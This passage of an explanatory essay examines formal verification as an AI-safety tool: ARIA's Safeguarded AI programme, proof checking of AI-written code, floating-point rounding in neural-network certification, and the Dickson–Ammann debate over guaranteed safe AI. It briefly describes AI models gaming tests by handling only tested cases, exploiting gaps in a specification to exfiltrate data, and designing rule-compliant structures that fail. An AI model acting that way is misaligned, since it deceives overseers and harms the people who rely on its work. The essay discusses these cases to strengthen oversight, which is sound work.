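The largest public effort to put this into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper for advanced AI in areas such as energy, and to build support for making gatekeepers a condition of using powerful systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of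 the necessary abilities anyway.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme has therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often send their data over the internet. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

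This goal is much less ambitious than the original one. A verified firewall would make it harder for an AI to break into a power station, but it wouldn't show that an AI running the power station was safe. The advantage of the new goal is that people already know how to specify much of what a firewall should do.

### Proving facts about what an AI produces

An AI that writes a firewall doesn't have to be verified. The firewall may have a few thousand lines of code and a clear specification, while the AI has perhaps a trillion weights and no complete specification. If a checker accepts the proof about the firewall, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the code was competent, careless or hostile. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code with all its bugs.

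A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that handles only the tested cases. Dalrymple notes that a proof checker is much harder to fool, because the code has to be correct in all cases.

Vibecheck shows the difference between trusting a product and trusting its producer. When it reports that a network breaks a requirement, it supplies an input that anyone can run through the network to confirm this, so it doesn't matter that an AI wrote the tool. When it reports that a requirement holds, users have to trust the tool's code unless it also produces a proof they can check separately.

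Many things people want from AI have no adequate specification. Nobody can state precisely what makes a negotiating strategy fair or medical advice wise, so nobody can prove that an answer has those qualities. For such tasks, people still need evidence about the AI itself. An agent's individual actions are sometimes easier to check. The company with the payments agent could require each payment instruction to come with a record showing that the amount and account match an approved invoice, and have a small verified program check the record before any money moves.

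A hostile or careless AI can also exploit gaps in a specification. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that sorts the list correctly but also emails it to a competitor. The company has to add that the output must contain exactly the same names as the input and that the program must not send data anywhere.

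Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. For the sorting program, such a tool would only need to show the company that its specification allows an empty list.

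## Checking that a proof holds for the running system

Even a correct proof of the right requirement may not cover the system people use. Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a formula with exact numbers, but the program that runs the network rounds the results of most of its calculations. If the program controls a machine, the machine's sensors and brakes add errors too, and these are usually much larger.

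Some software avoids rounding. A bank can store amounts as whole cents, which computers add exactly, so a proof about the $5,000 limit can hold for the program as it runs. Neural networks nearly always use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, so a proof that ignores rounding may be false for the running program even if it is true for the formula.

### A sum with three answers

In exact arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 1. On a computer it can be 0, 1 or 2.

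The usual 64-bit floating-point format has 53 significant binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2^53 (about nine quadrillion), but only the even ones between 2^53 and 2^54. A computer that adds 1 to 2^53 therefore has to round the result to 2^53 or 2^53 + 2.

| Order of operations | Rounding mode | After the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, then subtract 2^53 | To the nearest number (the default) | 2^53 | 0 |
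| Add 1, then subtract 2^53 | Down | 2^53 | 0 |
| Add 1, then subtract 2^53 | Up | 2^53 + 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 2^53, then add 1 | Any | 0 | 1 |

In the default mode, 2^53 + 1 is exactly halfway between its two neighbours, and the rule for ties picks 2^53.

Many verifiers account for rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the exact answer always lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the running program's output can still fall outside these bounds.

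In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts first makes no rounding errors, so both of its bounds are 1. If the program adds first, it returns 0, which is outside those bounds. A verifier that added first would get bounds of 0 and 2, which cover every result in the table. Szász and colleagues show that if a program may add numbers in any order, every standard format and rounding mode has some sum that a verifier can get wrong by choosing an unlucky order.

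Trying every order is impractical for all but short sums, since there are over 34 million ways to add ten numbers. A verifier would need only the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but there is no simple rule for finding them. For example, starting with the largest numbers doesn't always work. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. They also built networks that every verifier they tested wrongly certified for some of the conditions in which the networks could run.

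The problem is much easier if the program always adds in the same order. A verifier that copies this order, along with the program's precision and rounding mode, gets bounds that cover the program's output. The reproducible software that Thinking Machines Lab wrote for language models would therefore also help people prove things about them, though each proof would hold only for that software on one type of chip.

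### A certificate that allows for rounding

Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can make a certificate false, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) investigated this for image classifiers and built a certifier that accounts for rounding.

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the top score and another label's score. A certifier uses the classifier's weights to calculate a number K such that changing the image by a distance r changes the margin by at most K × r. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixels. If the margin is greater than K × r for every other label, no change of up to r can alter the classifier's choice. With K = 1 and r = 0.3, an image whose smallest margin is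 0.50 gets a certificate.

This reasoning is valid for the formula, but rounding can shift the program's scores slightly however little the image changes, so an image that only just passes the check may get a false certificate. Murray tested whether K is usually a cautious enough estimate to prevent this. The test covered three classifiers and used an earlier certifier that had been formally verified and did its own calculations in exact fractions. A search found 30 false certificates for each classifier and then stopped.

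All of the false certificates were for tiny distances, from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. One step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, about 2,000 times the largest of these distances, so two different images from a normal camera can't be that close together. At the distances people normally use to test these classifiers, between 0.141 and 0.3, the search found no false certificates for any of the test images. It could have missed some, but rounding seems to be a very small problem for ordinarily trained networks like these. It is a bigger problem if an attacker controls the weights. Murray showed that such an attacker can produce false certificates at the normal distances too.

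The new certifier repairs the check by subtracting the largest possible effect of rounding. It calculates E₁, a limit on the rounding error in the margin for the original image, and E₂, a limit that holds for every image within distance r. It then reasons as follows:

1. The exact margin for the original image is at least the program's margin minus E₁.
2. Changing the image by up to r lowers the exact margin by at most K × r.
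3. The program's margin for the changed image is at least the exact margin minus E₂.

So the label is safe if the program's margin is greater than K × r + E₁ + E₂. Suppose E₁ and E₂ are both 0.01. The margin must then be greater than 0.32, so the image with a margin of 0.50 still passes. An image with a margin of 0.31 fails, though it would have passed the old check.

To find these limits, the certifier goes through the network one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a factor a, and its own rounding adds at most an amount b. If a is 2 and b is one millionth in every layer, the error after eight layers is at most 255 millionths. The limits hold whatever order the program adds numbers in, so they avoid the difficulty that Szász and colleagues found. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

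Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches found, including those on the altered networks. It also rejects some images whose labels are safe. The table shows the percentage of test cases that received a certificate. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the results to tighten the limits on rounding error.

| Test set | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
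|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters, 62 labels) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters, 47 labels) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the handwritten digits, the new check settles most of what the search left open. At most 0.24% of the test images could have had a false certificate at the normal distance, because the check proves the rest safe. The colour photos lost far more certificates because the limit on rounding error grows with the size of the input, and a photo's 3,072 numbers make it large compared with the change it has to withstand. A network with the same hidden layers as the photo network lost only 1.16 percentage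 points on handwritten characters.

These networks are much smaller than leading language models. The largest has about four million weights, so a model with a trillion is roughly 240,000 times bigger. With 16-bit numbers, which language models commonly use, the certifier could not certify any test case. Murray's theory also does not cover functions that round their own results, such as the exponentials in a transformer, or the special ways AI chips combine calculations. It proves only that small changes to an input do not change the label the network assigns.

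A proof checker verified Murray's theory, but nobody has formally verified Murray's certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray tested it against the earlier verified certifier, and the two gave the same results for the parts they have in common.

### A robot that should stop in time

Suppose engineers prove that a warehouse robot always stops 10 cm from a person. The proof assumes that the robot knows exactly how far away the person is and how far it will roll after braking. But the sensor can overestimate the distance by up to 3 cm, and the robot can roll up to 4 cm further than calculated. If both errors are at their largest, it stops 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 cm from the person. The engineers can still promise that the robot won't touch anyone who is standing still, but to promise a gap of 10 cm, they would have to make it aim for 17 cm.

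Rounding hardly matters here. A 32-bit number can store a distance of about a metre to within 60 billionths of a metre, and the sensor's error can be 500,000 times larger than that.

The proof's guarantee depends on both limits being right. Suppose dust makes the sensor overestimate the distance by 8 cm. If the robot also rolls 4 cm too far, it is 2 cm short of the space it needs and hits the person. If it rolls only 1 cm too far, it stops 1 cm short of the person. An error beyond its limit doesn't always cause an accident, because the spare 3 cm can absorb a total excess of up to that amount. Beyond that, the proof no longer rules out a collision.

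The collision risk also depends on whether 3 cm and 4 cm are limits or typical errors. If they are the standard deviations of independent errors that follow a bell curve, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 cm. The robot then hits the person whenever the combined error is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction. This happens in about 2.3% of stops, whereas an engineer who read the numbers as limits would have expected no collisions.

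A safety margin can cover sensor noise, worn brakes, rounding and any other effect that the engineers have correctly bounded in their model, but it may not cover a cause they left out. The proof assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 cm in the half second it might take to stop, so the 10 cm margin is far too small. Once the engineers think of this, they can add a maximum walking speed to the model and make the robot aim for at least 75 + 3 + 4 = 82 cm.

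A bigger margin can't make up for some omitted causes. If the sensor doesn't register people in black clothing, the robot never starts to brake for them. If a power cut disables the brakes, trying to brake earlier doesn't help. The first problem requires a different sensor, and the second requires brakes that close by themselves when the power fails.

They can also check the model's assumptions while the robot is running. If it has two sensors and each is accurate to within 3 cm, their readings can't differ by more than 6 cm. A larger difference proves that at least one has exceeded its limit, and the robot can slow down or stop. But if fog makes both sensors overestimate by 8 cm, their readings will match and the check won't detect the error.

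### Dickson's objections

Some researchers hope to prove the safety of systems far more complex than a warehouse robot. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats cannot be achieved in the near term. The post criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe systems and the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

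Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols, and only approximately to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

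Many threats also involve systems that nobody can model in enough detail. Dickson argues that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measurements to start from. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared proposals of this kind to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

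Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but thought it wouldn't help much with modelling the world until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Murray's work is a small piece of evidence against the second claim, because Murray developed the formal definitions as well as the proofs for the theory of rounding errors with Claude Code and ChatGPT. But floating-point arithmetic is easier to model than human biology because it follows a published standard.

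### Replies from supporters

Ammann, who helped develop the framework, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that engineers may not need complete measurements because a model can use ranges, like the one for the cooling system. The robot's limits of 3 cm and 4 cm work the same way.

Ammann applies this to DNA. Predicting how often a patient will cough would require an impossible simulation, but to show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and approve the virus only if no pairing could help it get in. Cautious checks normally reject some safe cases, and this one would reject some useful gene therapies. A more serious weakness is that it covers only how viruses get into cells. Dickson had already pointed out that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

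Steve Omohundro suggested a more modest goal in the discussion under Dickson's post. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse to make any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had judged it safe. Engineers would then have to prove that the machine enforces this rule, which is much more feasible than proving something about human biology. The rule resembles the requirement for a second person to approve large payments, and it has the same limitation, since the proof wouldn't show that the authority's judgement was right.

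Dickson accepted that guarantees about rough approximations might be possible over short periods. Ammann replied that a short period can be enough if there is a reliable backup. A capable controller runs the system, and a simpler one that engineers have verified is ready to take over. The capable controller only has to keep the system in a state from which the simple one can still bring it to safety, so each check only has to cover the next couple of steps. The warehouse robot could check every tenth of a second that its emergency brake would still stop it in time.

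Every guarantee about a physical system depends on assumptions, so monitoring the running system is useful even when there is a proof. The proof here applies only if the sensor error stays below 3 cm, and monitoring helps to find out whether it does. One critic of Ammann's reply wrongly objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The critic's better objection was that it was laughable to think anyone could find cautious models that were still precise enough to be useful. If the engineers could guarantee only that the sensor error stays below 10 metres, the robot could be provably safe only by never going near anyone.

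How precise a cautious model can be depends on the subject. Ammann says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, but concedes that it suits chatbots poorly. Another reader of the reply asked how anyone could produce a cautious model of human psychology to guarantee that an AI wouldn't exploit it. Nobody has a useful one, so Dickson is right about threats that work through persuasion.

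### Probabilities and opponents

Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that Dalrymple and colleagues' framework requires only a proven limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that for the worst threats, this limit would have to be extremely close to zero, because a machine that makes a dangerous virus 1% of the time is not safe enough. Dickson also suspected that proving even a weak limit would take nearly as much modelling as proving a strong one.

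The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. A proven risk limit of one in a billion, which lies between zero and 1%, would be extremely valuable. But such a limit needs evidence about how often its assumptions fail. If engineers prove that the robot is safe whenever the sensor works properly, and the sensor fails in one stop out of 10,000, the proof alone can't put the chance of a collision below one in 10,000.

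This is harder when an opponent can look for cases where an assumption fails. Omohundro pointed out that engineers follow well-tested rules to build bridges that last a very long time, and that a proof checker could confirm that a bridge designed by an AI follows the same rules. Another participant replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that an AI whose goal was to make the bridge collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that today's rules aren't strong enough against such an opponent, but argued that this is a reason to write better rules and prove that designs follow them.

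A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there. An attack called Rowhammer violates this assumption. By repeatedly reading certain memory cells, an attacker can change the contents of nearby cells, so the attack can work even if the proof has no errors.

Omissions can be just as damaging when nobody intends harm. In 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. One participant in the discussion noted that it would be trivial to prove from a circuit diagram that the ship would keep its power, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro answered that engineers should put limits on the probability of such failures and design for them, for example with an anchor that drops automatically when the systems go down. Such an anchor works whatever caused the power cut, including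 causes that nobody listed.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even if a proof gets all of this right, people still have to know that the machine in front of them is the one it describes. Dickson notes that a buyer can't easily confirm that every wire and transistor matches the design, or that the manufacturer didn't add a secret way in. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can check even less, because the company could send them a valid proof about one system and run another.

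Ammann proposes using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular system. A chip that the company can't alter would compute a fingerprint of the weights and software, which users could check to confirm that the company hadn't swapped the program. Somebody would still have to inspect the chip. That would be less work than inspecting the whole system, but the need for it supports Dickson's view that proofs about physical machines will need physical inspections too.
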